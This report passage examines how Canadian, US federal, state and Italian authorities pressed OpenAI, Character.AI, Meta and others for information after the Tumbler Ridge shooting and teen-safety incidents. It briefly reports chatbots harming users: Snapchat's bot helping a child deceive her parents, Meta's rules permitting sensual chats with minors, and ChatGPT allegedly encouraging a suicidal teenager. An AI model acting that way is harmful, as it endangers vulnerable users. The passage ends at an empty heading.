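In February 2026, seven months before The New York Times published the two employees' warnings, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff had disagreed about whether to alert Canadian police to a ChatGPT user who later committed a mass shooting. Canada's federal government had no AI regulator that could demand an explanation, so a minister summoned the company.

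### What OpenAI decided in June 2025

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. Some employees had urged the company to contact them, according to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*.

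About eight months later, on 10 February 2026, the attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She killed her mother and younger brother at home, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She then killed herself, so reports of nine deaths include her.

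OpenAI told the police about the account only after the shooting. Its rule for contacting them may have been too strict, or managers may have misapplied a reasonable rule. An outsider would need to see both the company's criteria and the conversations to find out which.

### A summons backed by two unfinished bills

Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on Tuesday 24 February. Sean Fraser (justice), Gary Anandasangaree (public safety) and Marc Miller (culture) joined him. OpenAI came at Solomon's request, and there is no sign that he could have penalised it for staying away, although "summoned" makes the meeting sound compulsory.

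OpenAI still had a good reason to attend, because the government was already drafting bills on privacy and online harms and had not decided whether either would cover chatbots. Fraser made the threat explicit the next day, saying that he expected changes from OpenAI and that "if they're not forthcoming very quickly, the government's going to be making changes" (Osman, 2026, *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings*). The British politicians who challenged Google over Gemini could not make a similar threat.

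Solomon said on the night of the meeting that he was disappointed OpenAI had not presented substantial new safety measures. Anandasangaree was more generous, saying the company was cooperating with the investigation and had been transparent about its practices, though there were still "a lot of unanswered questions".

### What OpenAI promised in its letter

Two days after the meeting, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy listed the company's commitments in a letter to Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). Most of them extended something OpenAI was already doing.

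| Commitment | New or already in place | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the criteria for referring users to the police | OpenAI had already changed the criteria "several months ago"; working on them with the Canadian government was new | Very little, unless OpenAI publishes the criteria and the number of referrals |
| Set up direct contacts with Canadian police | New, at the ministers' request | The police can confirm that the contacts exist |
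| Direct users in distress to local help | An expansion of an existing commitment | Anyone in Canada can test some of ChatGPT's replies |
| Catch banned users who open new accounts | A promise to strengthen an existing system | Very little, because only OpenAI can measure how often it misses them |
| Periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated detection | Presented as a further commitment | Nothing, unless OpenAI publishes the results |

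The most important changes were to the referral criteria. OpenAI could now refer users to law enforcement even if they had not discussed the target, means or timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts helped it assess difficult cases. The broader criteria were sensible, since somebody planning an attack has no particular reason to tell a chatbot where or when it will happen. But OpenAI had made these changes before the ministers asked for anything. O'Leary also mentioned "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", without saying whether OpenAI would publish figures or only show them to the government.

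The police contacts were the clearest concession to the ministers. They should help OpenAI get information to the right officers quickly once it decides to make a referral, but they would not have helped in June 2025, when OpenAI decided against one.

The promise about local help is the easiest for the public to test. A researcher can type a worrying message and see whether ChatGPT suggests a Canadian helpline, but a few short tests would not show how it responds to a troubled user over weeks of conversation.

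O'Leary committed OpenAI to catching more of the banned users who return, but set no target or date. The commitment was necessary because, as she disclosed in the same paragraph, OpenAI's existing system for detecting such users had missed the attacker. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered her second ChatGPT account and told them about it. Banning her was the main action OpenAI had taken in June 2025, and it had not kept her off ChatGPT.

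O'Leary also disclosed that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the original account to the police "if it were discovered today". The admission is easier to believe because it could hurt OpenAI in the lawsuits it had reason to expect. Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm it without seeing the criteria and the conversations.

The admission also raised the question of when OpenAI had changed its criteria. "Several months" before 26 February is well before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force by then, OpenAI apparently had not applied them to accounts it had already banned, or it would probably have found this one. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that its journalists asked exactly when the changes had taken effect. OpenAI had not answered similar questions the day before, and O'Leary gave no date in the letter.

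David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the commitments "cold comfort" for Tumbler Ridge. He argued that companies could not be trusted to set their own thresholds for reporting users, especially when they faced no apparent consequences for failing to meet them. He wanted a national minimum for every company.

### What Altman added in March

Solomon said that he still lacked details, and on 4 March he spoke to Altman by video. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, the commitments from the call closely mirrored those in the letter. Solomon did announce three additions:

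- OpenAI would review cases it had flagged in the past and report any that met the new criteria to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force.
- It would consider how to include Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and law enforcement when it assessed high-risk cases involving Canadian users.
- It would provide a report on its new systems for identifying high-risk offenders and repeat violators. Solomon would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine this report and advise him.

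The review of old cases was the most valuable of these, because it could identify other people whom OpenAI had banned but never reported. The public has only Solomon's word that Altman agreed to it. OpenAI's spokesperson described other steps to BetaKit but did not specifically confirm this one. Solomon could have asked Altman to put the promise in writing, with a deadline and a commitment to say how many cases the company had reviewed and referred. OpenAI does not appear to have published either number.

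The report for the Canadian institute does not appear to be public either. In late May, Giansante wrote that OpenAI had not yet provided its plan for meeting the goals in its February letter.

The ministerial summons got OpenAI to respond quickly. Solomon had a written reply two days after his meeting, while Casar and his colleagues waited two or three weeks for replies to their letters about the hacking incidents. But Solomon had no power to make OpenAI produce documents. The meeting and the call were also private, so when the two sides described the call differently, the public had no transcript to check.

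### What Solomon had not seen

In September, the American magazine Mother Jones reported on the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT interactions* that Solomon's office then said he had not previously known about them. The office added that the magazine's report raised serious questions about how OpenAI had responded to warning signs, and that it was too early to call the company's measures since the shooting sufficient.

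For seven months, Solomon had been negotiating over a decision without seeing the main evidence for it. He could not tell whether OpenAI's old criteria were wrong or its managers had misapplied them, and he could not check the company's claim that its new criteria would have caught the account.

Because the press had exposed OpenAI's failure to call the police, the ministers focused their requests on when the company should do so. They had less reason to press OpenAI on how ChatGPT had replied to the attacker, which has since become a central issue in the lawsuits against the company. O'Leary's letter addressed the chatbot's behaviour only with general promises about de-escalation and local support.

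OpenAI had defensible reasons not to give ministers the conversations. The police were still investigating, and a company should not make a habit of giving politicians users' private messages on request. But without exposing anybody's messages, it could still have given Solomon the full referral criteria in confidence, the date it changed them, and the number of Canadian users it had banned or reported for violence.

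### British Columbia's routes to the records

British Columbia's Information and Privacy Commissioner, an independent watchdog, had legal power to demand documents. In February the commissioner's office asked OpenAI about its policies and practices and about "specific interactions" between its applications and the attacker. OpenAI did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce the information in September. OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, as The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

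The commissioner can therefore compel OpenAI to produce documents, which Solomon could not do, but has had to wait much longer. OpenAI can challenge an order it considers too broad, and the court may agree about some of the documents. The investigation is also narrower than the ministers' meeting. It concerns whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately, including whether its responses could influence a user's behaviour.

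After OpenAI refused to give British Columbia's government the chat records it had asked for, the province announced in July that it had hired law firms in Canada and the United States, as Hitchins (2026) reported in *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel*. On 21 September Attorney General Niki Sharma announced that the province had sued OpenAI for negligence in a federal court in San Francisco. Victims and their families had already filed similar claims in California.

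British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP about the account, and that the company's leaders rejected the advice. This goes further than The Wall Street Journal's account of an internal discussion. If it is true, the most important documents are the recommendation and the leaders' reply. No court has tested this allegation or the province's claim that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy", which depends partly on what the police would have done.

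Sharma said the province sued in the United States because OpenAI had made its decision there. OpenAI argued in motions to dismiss dozens of the other claims that the cases belonged in British Columbia. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company said many witnesses and records were in the province, where a court could more easily compel people to testify and order records to be produced. Both sides have a point, because evidence about the attacker's life, her medical care and her access to guns is mostly in Canada, while evidence about why OpenAI did not call the police, which matters more to anyone interested in AI safety, is probably mostly in California.

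A lawsuit can make documents public in two steps. The parties first obtain evidence from each other, usually in private. If they then file some of it with the court, the public can generally read it unless a judge agrees to seal it. OpenAI and Altman, who is also a defendant, tried to keep the chat logs secret at the second step.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled against them on 3 December and ordered the release of the logs on 8 December. She found that OpenAI had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access. Her answers to its three main arguments were persuasive:

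- **The police investigation.** The RCMP had not asked her to seal anything.
- **Privacy law in British Columbia.** OpenAI had referred to it only vaguely, and no person or organisation from the province had asserted a privacy interest. The provincial government opposed sealing.
- **The US Stored Communications Act**, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. OpenAI had not shown that this law applied to ChatGPT.

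Corley allowed narrow redactions that the plaintiffs requested, and she held back conversations about weapons and explosives. The parties have 14 days to propose how to file those under seal. This handles dangerous material better than the blanket secrecy OpenAI wanted, because the judge and the parties can still use the material.

The logs will let the public see much of what ChatGPT told the attacker. They will not include OpenAI's internal staff discussions, the wording of its referral criteria in June 2025 or the number of similar users it had decided not to report. The plaintiffs can seek those records if their cases proceed, but if OpenAI settles first, the public might never see them.

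### The privacy objection to reporting more users

If OpenAI reports more people to the police, it will also report more people who would never have hurt anyone. It has hundreds of millions of users, so if it wrongly reported one in 100,000 of them, police could read the private conversations of thousands of people. Some people might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and so not hear about a crisis line when they most need to.

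Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference with chatbots. The technology commentator Amber Mac disagreed, because developers design chatbots to be agreeable and persuasive. Her point is a strong reason to regulate how chatbots reply, but a weaker reason to send more conversations to the police, since the user's messages are just as private however the chatbot replies.

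Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, worried that governments would always find a reason to demand more personal data once they could. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, supported regulating chatbots but thought the government would have to define any reporting threshold very narrowly. *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026) also quotes Taylor Owen of McGill University, who replied that companies already monitor conversations: "We just don't know how and by whom".

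Giansante compared AI companies to banks, which must report transactions linked to money laundering, and to health professionals, who must report some dangerous patients. She argued that no institution should set its own reporting standard when public safety is at risk. The comparison supports having a legal standard but doesn't show where to set it. A doctor can question a patient before deciding whether the danger is real, while OpenAI's reviewers may have only a few alarming messages from someone who could be writing a novel.

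Owen's argument is the most useful for deciding what to do first. Without figures on how many users companies report, and how often the police find a real danger, nobody can tell whether the current thresholds are too high or too low. Companies could publish these figures without exposing any user, but they would have more reason to keep the exact criteria confidential, because someone planning violence could read them and avoid the wording that triggers a review.

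### What the federal bill would require

The Government of Canada (2026) introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, on 10 June. It would cover large chatbot services as well as social media, and create a regulator called the Digital Safety Commission. Fraser had threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not change, but the bill does not require companies to report dangerous users to the police. Geist (2026) welcomed the lack of such a requirement in *Everything All At Once*, having argued since March that companies should instead be open about their reporting policies.

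The bill would require each company to publish a digital safety plan. The plan would include the criteria and processes, "if any", that the company uses to decide whether to notify the police about content that suggests a risk of death or serious injury. The company would also have to report in the plan how many notifications it had made and in what circumstances. A company could comply with weak criteria, or apparently by admitting that it had none, but the public could at least compare companies. OpenAI would have to publish figures that O'Leary only hinted at in the letter.

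The bill would also require a chatbot service to interrupt a conversation if the user expressed an intention to commit self-harm or serious violence, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Geist called this the "direct legislative answer to Tumbler Ridge".

The new commission could summon witnesses and order companies to produce documents, which Solomon could not do in February. The largest fines would be the greater of 5% of a company's global revenue and 20 million Canadian dollars, according to *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys. GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, notes that the commission could also issue guidance on when services should contact the police. A review after five years, which should have several years of companies' figures to draw on, would consider whether to make reporting to the police compulsory.

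Sharma said the bill fell short of what British Columbia had wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). An Epoch Times article on the bill's AI provisions instead warned that unclear duties and large fines would make companies too cautious. That is plausible, because a company might fear a fine for missing a danger much more than criticism for reporting a harmless user. Publishing the number of reports would make excessive reporting easier to notice, but would not prevent it.

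Parliament had not passed the bill by 5 December. The House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form, but the committee has focused mostly on a ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

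Even then, the disclosures could take a long time. Cabinet still has to decide how many users a service needs before the law applies to it. An opposition MP told the House that the government itself estimated the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to get started (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). Canadians may therefore have to wait until 2028 to read OpenAI's criteria for calling the police, unless the company publishes them voluntarily or a court makes them public first.

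## US senators and the Federal Trade Commission question chatbot companies about children

US senators began asking chatbot companies about children's safety in March 2023, almost three years before Solomon summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. Like him, they could not make a company produce documents. But in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency for consumer protection and competition, ordered seven companies to answer many of the same questions under oath.

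### The early letters

Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the heads of Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Snap less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. A Washington Post reporter had posed as a 13-year-old girl on Snapchat, and its chatbot had suggested how she could lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. Bennet asked what safety features the companies had for young users, what they did with children's data and how they audited their models, according to Nextgov's *‘Alarming Content’ from AI Chatbots Raises Child Safety Concerns, Senator Says*. He also asked how many employees worked on AI safety, and how many of them focused on younger users.

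The staffing question was the best of these because the answer is a number, which a company can't easily replace with a general statement. None of the five companies appears to have published its reply. Two and a half years later, the FTC ordered four of the five to state how many of their people worked on safety.

In April 2025 two Democratic senators, Alex Padilla and Peter Welch, wrote to Character.AI, Chai and Luka, the maker of Replika. All three offer companion chatbots, which play a character and talk to the user like a friend or partner. Several families had sued Character.AI, including the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who died by suicide, as CNN's *Senators demand information from AI companion apps following kids’ safety concerns, lawsuits* (2025) reports.

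Because Character.AI and Chai had recently added safety features, the senators asked how many people used the companies' safety measures and how well they worked, according to *Welch, Padilla Probe AI Chatbot Apps on Safeguards for Children* (2025), from Senator Welch's office. This was a better question than Bennet's about which features existed, since a parental control does little if hardly any parents turn it on.

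That September, Character.AI said it had given senators on the Judiciary Committee the information they requested earlier in the year, according to Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* (2025). It probably meant its reply to Padilla and Welch, who both sit on that committee. Their letter may therefore have gotten the company to answer, but parents and researchers can't read the answers.

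### Meta's leaked rules

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of a leaked document containing Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The rules had allowed the chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Meta therefore made the most urgent change in response to a journalist, before any senator wrote.

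Josh Hawley, who investigated OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach a year later, opened an investigation into Meta as chairman of a Judiciary subcommittee on crime. He asked the company to provide its chatbot policies, and its communications about them, by 19 September. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to testify. According to Senator Bennet's office, a bipartisan group of senators including Schatz, Hawley and Britt also asked Meta how it had developed its policies on minors. They wanted Meta to stop targeting advertisements at under-18s and to spend more on research into how chatbots affect children's development (Senator Schatz's office's *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*).

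Three parents testified at Hawley's hearing on 16 September. Two days later he sent document requests to Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, due by 17 October. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), published by Senator Hawley's office, includes the text, in which he offered to discuss a confidentiality agreement for sensitive material. This offer made refusal harder to defend. But before he had seen the documents, Hawley also told the companies that their products were "responsible" for harming children, which gave their lawyers a reason to be cautious about cooperating.

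Around the start of October, two other senior Republican senators asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Character.AI about age checks, content restrictions, human auditing and the reporting of safety incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Escalates Probe Into AI Companies Over Youth Safety* (2025). Including the FTC's questions, OpenAI, Google and Character.AI received three overlapping sets within about a month. A company could fairly complain about the duplication, but it could also reuse its answers.

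### What four senators asked of eight companies in December

Most of these letters were about how the companies protect children. But in December 2025 Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and Brian Schatz, who had led the 2024 letter to OpenAI about its treatment of staff, wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Luka, Character.AI and xAI. They asked mainly for better disclosure. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, also signed, according to *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025), from Britt's office.

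The senators sought 11 commitments from each company. Their main requests were to:

- publish safety information about new models promptly and consistently
- research the long-term psychological effects of chatbots on users
- disclose whether they use chatbot data for targeted advertising
- work with outside experts on safety evaluations
- keep earlier promises to disclose national security risks, such as those many companies had made in Seoul.

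The senators called model cards the closest thing AI has to "nutrition labels". They complained that companies may publish the cards after releasing the product, leave out known risks, or fail to update them while the model is in use. Developers also decide for themselves which releases count as major, sometimes without explanation (Senator Schatz's office's *Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies*). These criticisms were accurate, and Google had shown two of the problems that spring when it called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" and published its model card late.

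The comparison with food labels is a good argument for a law, but a weaker one for the voluntary commitments the senators requested. American food companies print the same facts in the same format because federal rules require it. If each company could choose what to list, shoppers would struggle to compare products, as readers of model cards do now. A label also describes a product that stays the same, while a chatbot may behave well in a short test and badly after weeks of conversation with a distressed teenager, so the request for long-term research was at least as important as the request for better cards.

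Outside testers had similar complaints. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, testified at Hawley's hearing. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), he said his group invites companies to disclose information for each of its risk assessments, but that they often provide none. Even some opponents of heavier regulation want more transparency. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argued against bans and age verification but listed transparency among the best ways to protect children.

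The companies had until 8 January 2026 to answer. The table shows what they told the press when the letters came out, according to *Senators ask AI companies to commit to safety disclosures, citing teen suicides*, an NBC News report republished by NBC News Clone.

| Company | Response to the press |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pointed to its transparency website |
| Meta | Pointed to its transparency website |
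| Character.AI | Was reviewing the letter and looked forward to engaging with the senators |
| Microsoft | Declined to comment |
| Google, Luka, OpenAI, xAI | Did not immediately respond |

Anthropic and Meta gave a reporter a reasonable first answer, but it was not sufficient for the senators. The letters sought a commitment to publish the same information with the next model, and a website only shows what a company publishes today. Meta also had to answer a specific question about advertising, because it had announced in October that it would start using people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements they see.

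None of the eight companies' formal replies appears to be public. The senators could have put more pressure on the companies to answer by publishing a table of the 11 commitments with a yes, a no or a blank for each company. They would not have needed legal power to do this.

A public promise of prompt disclosure would also have had some legal value. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case against a company that broke such a promise. For the same reason, a careful lawyer might advise a company to point to a website instead of promising anything.

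Schatz has since introduced a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, to give parents more control over children's use of chatbots (Senator Schatz's office's *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill To Protect Kids On AI Chatbot Platforms*). Some bereaved parents prefer a stricter bill, the GUARD Act. They criticised proposals limited to "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support", but did not name the Cruz-Schatz bill, which OpenAI had welcomed (Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*, 2026).

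### How a section 6(b) order works

Under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the FTC can require most businesses to file reports or answer specific questions in writing. The version in the U.S. Code (2011) exempts banks and some other businesses. The agency can use this power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. For the study of companion chatbots, the process was:

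1. The FTC adopted a resolution on 10 September 2025 that described the study and authorised compulsory demands. The only evidence it cited was media reports that some companies had not adequately tested or monitored their products' effects on children (FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information*).
2. The three commissioners voted unanimously to send orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, as the FTC (2025) announced the next day. Meta owns Instagram, so the orders went to six corporate groups.
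3. Each company had 14 days to tell FTC staff whether it held all the information. If it didn't, it had to identify whoever did.
4. Each company had 45 days from receiving the order to file a "special report" with the supporting documents. An official who had prepared or supervised the report had to swear to it, and the company had to explain any incomplete answer (FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*).
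5. FTC staff analyse the answers, and usually publish a report with recommendations.

A company that objects to an order can ask FTC staff to narrow a question, or petition the FTC to limit or cancel the order. If the company refuses to comply, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce the order, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains. If a company still hasn't filed 30 days after a notice of default, it must also pay a penalty that grows daily, according to the statute on GovInfo.

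The FTC can demand much more information from companies than it can publish. It told the companies that it would report their confidential commercial and financial information only in aggregate or anonymously. If a company marks other material confidential, the agency generally has to give the company ten days' notice before disclosing that material (FTC (2025)). The FTC might therefore report publicly that several companies had rejected a safeguard because of its cost, without naming them.

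DLA Piper also notes that the FTC doesn't use the answers for law enforcement, though a study can influence which companies or practices it investigates later. Keeping the answers out of law enforcement should make companies somewhat more willing to answer frankly. But if a company admits something serious, the agency may have to start a separate investigation and ask for the evidence again.

### What the FTC asked

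The order has 23 numbered questions, many in several parts, and most cover the period since January 2022. Those that bear most directly on safety are about:

- **Sexual content.** How did the company decide whether to allow sexual conversations, including with minors, and how common are they in each age group?
- **Safeguards.** Which did it consider or test, before and after launch, and why did it reject any of them?
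- **Release decisions.** What standards did a product have to meet, how did the company test for harm, and what was the job title of the person who approved the release?
- **Age checks.** Which methods has it used or considered, and what happens when a user's messages suggest that the user is a child?
- **Complaints.** How many did it receive each month, by topic and age group? The company also had to hand over the complaints themselves, with identifying details removed.
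- **Staff concerns.** What have employees and contractors warned about, and what did the company do in response?
- **Time and money.** How long do users in each age group spend with the chatbot, how much revenue do they bring in, and how does the company plan to keep them talking?
- **Research.** What studies does the company know of that connect its product to harm?

The question about rejected safeguards is probably the most valuable. A model card usually lists the safeguards a company adopted, and any such list looks like an achievement. If managers rejected a safeguard that worked in tests because teenagers would chat less, that decision is much better evidence of the company's priorities. Hardly any company would volunteer this information, and few outsiders would know enough to ask about a particular case.

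The question about staff concerns also covers warnings like the two OpenAI employees' emails, which lawmakers learned of in 2026 only through the press. The FTC asked for all such documents without knowing whether any existed. It defined documents to include chat messages and company-related material on employees' own devices. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak said she was concerned by reports that companies' own employees might have warned them about inadequate protection for young users, according to The Washington Times (2025).

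Some of the questions are too broad. The FTC defines a "negative impact" in its order as any actual or potential adverse effect, then asks for the date, the user's age group and the company's response for every output the company has associated with such an effect. A service with millions of users might not be able to compile this in 45 days. The FTC invited companies to negotiate narrower questions, which is sensible, but these talks are private, so the public can't tell what the agency agreed to drop.

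The FTC's choice of companies is a more serious weakness. It did not send orders to Luka or Chai, although companion chatbots are their main business and Padilla and Welch had questioned both in April. It also left out Microsoft and Anthropic. For these four companies, the main federal attempt to get answers about children remained letters that they did not have to answer.

Senators can also ask the FTC to include their questions in a study. Schiff and Padilla (2025), in *Letter from Sens Schiff and Padilla to FTC Chairman Ferguson*, asked the agency to collect aggregated data on heavy users, especially teenagers, whom a company's systems had flagged for self-harm and who then abruptly stopped using the service. Some of these users may have deleted the app or started to feel better, so the number would not be a count of deaths. Only the companies have the data to compare the rate with that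 of similar users who were not flagged, and a large difference would be a good reason to investigate.

### Hawley's requests compared with the orders

Hawley and the FTC questioned the same five companies eight days apart, so their methods are easy to compare.

| | Hawley's request | FTC order |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 18 September 2025 | 10 September 2025 |
| Companies | Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Snap | The same five, plus Instagram and xAI |
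| Deadline | 17 October | 45 days after the company received the order |
| Form of the answer | Documents and data listed in an annex | A sworn report, with documents |
| Consequence of refusing | None, unless the subcommittee issued a subpoena | A court order and daily penalties |
| Confidentiality | Open to negotiation with the subcommittee's staff | Limits in the statute |
| Published by early December 2026 | Apparently nothing | Apparently no findings |

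The FTC very probably knows more than Hawley does, because the companies had to answer every question under oath. So far, their answers have not helped parents choose a chatbot or let researchers check a company's claims. The public has gained more from the order than from anything the companies filed, because the order shows what evidence a careful investigator would want.

Fifteen months is not unusually long for such a study. The FTC took about a year to publish a staff report (2025) on partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and almost four years to report on social media and video streaming services. But chatbots change quickly, so a report in 2027 or later would mostly describe products the companies had already replaced. The agency could reduce this problem by publishing early summaries of answers that are easy to aggregate, such as the number of complaints about minors.

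Congress could also get the answers without waiting for the report. The confidentiality rules don't stop the FTC from giving companies' filings to a congressional committee or subcommittee, though it must notify the company. Hawley's subcommittee could therefore ask the FTC for sworn answers to many of his questions. An ordinary senator acting alone can't get the filings this way.

CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported on 30 September 2026 that the FTC had begun a separate investigation of these companies. An investigation can lead to a case against a company, while a 6(b) study usually ends in a report.

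### What state attorneys general can demand

State attorneys general have used both letters and compulsory demands. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general from states and territories urged the major AI companies to protect children from sexualised and otherwise harmful conversations. Illinois, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee led the effort, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote again, this time about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions. They asked for independent audits, with auditors free to publish their findings without the company's approval.

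Neither letter required an answer, but state consumer protection laws generally let an attorney general demand documents before deciding whether to sue. A company that receives a letter from 44 attorneys general therefore has to consider that any of them could send a subpoena next. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton used this power to demand documents from Meta and Character.AI in August 2025.

A state that sues can also make some of the company's records public. Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI drew on company records showing more than 21.6 million American accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A complaint is one-sided because the state chooses the facts that best support its case. But it names the company and appears within months, while the FTC may publish its findings years later without naming companies.

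### Why companies added safeguards

Several companies changed their chatbots as these questions arrived. Meta announced new rules for how its chatbots talk to teenagers. OpenAI promised to try to detect users under 18 and to let parents set "blackout hours" when a teenager can't use ChatGPT. Character.AI went furthest, saying in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

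OpenAI made its promise hours before Hawley's hearing, as AM 920 The Answer's *Parents of teens who died by suicide after AI chatbot interactions* reports. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told CBS News that a "big, splashy announcement" on the eve of a damaging hearing was a common tactic. The hearing probably influenced the date, but it is much less likely to explain the decision, because engineers can't design an age detection system in the few days between a hearing notice and the hearing.

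OpenAI had a more pressing reason to act. In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April, sued the company. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI's own systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI began announcing new protections within days. The parents already had his conversations, so they could quote them without waiting for a court to order OpenAI to produce records. The lawsuit also gave the FTC evidence, and Mark Meador, one of its commissioners, then cited the case when he explained his vote for the orders.

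The causes are harder to separate at Character.AI. The company banned open-ended chat for minors about a year after the first family sued, six months after the letter from Padilla and Welch, and less than two months after the FTC's order. Senators also introduced a bill that October to ban companies from offering companion chatbots to minors. Character.AI's announcement mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. This is some evidence that official questions mattered, but the company denies a family's allegations in court, so it was unlikely to say that the lawsuit had persuaded it. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the company called its steps more conservative than those of its peers.

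Lawsuits were probably the strongest single source of pressure, because they could cost the companies a lot of money and gave the public detailed accounts of particular children's deaths. Senators and regulators added to that pressure by making it less likely that the companies could settle without changing their practices.

These safeguards also gave the public very little new evidence. Anyone can check whether ChatGPT offers parental controls, but only OpenAI knows how often its age detection mistakes a child for an adult or how many parents use the controls. Padilla and Welch had asked the companion companies for this kind of information, and the FTC later demanded it from OpenAI.

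### Settlements and the sale of Character.AI's records

Families who sue chatbot companies often settle before any internal documents become public, and a settlement usually ends the search for them. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that AI companion companies had settled five wrongful-death cases by August 2026. There is no sign that any of these settlements required a company to publish what it knew.

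Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, creating another obstacle to disclosure. Bankruptcy generally pauses private lawsuits against a company, so families who still want internal records may have to wait. States can usually continue to enforce their own laws, though. Two days after the filing, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues".

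Character.AI then planned an auction for 1 December that included chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the proposed $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer, a company formed a day before the bid. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They were right to object, because children who confided in a chatbot never agreed to let an unknown buyer read their chats.

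The privacy of the chats is more urgent, but a sale could also scatter the evidence of how the company handled safety. The attorneys general could ask the court to keep the children's conversations out of the sale and to make whoever takes over the company preserve its test results, complaints and staff warnings. The families, the states and the FTC may still need those records.

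## Regulators demand answers from X and xAI about Grok's sexual images

The FTC has yet to publish findings from its chatbot study. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority got OpenAI to publicly explain some of its practices in about four weeks. On 30 March it ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. The authority objected that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and didn't check users' ages. It then listed changes for OpenAI to make by the end of April.

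OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. By then it had published a fuller account of the personal data it used for training and given Europeans a form to object to that use. It also let people ask it to delete inaccurate information about them, and asked Italian users to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. The age question was a weak safeguard because a child could lie.

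In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in 2026. The suspension achieved much more than the fine, because OpenAI had to make changes to get its Italian users back.

### What Grok produced

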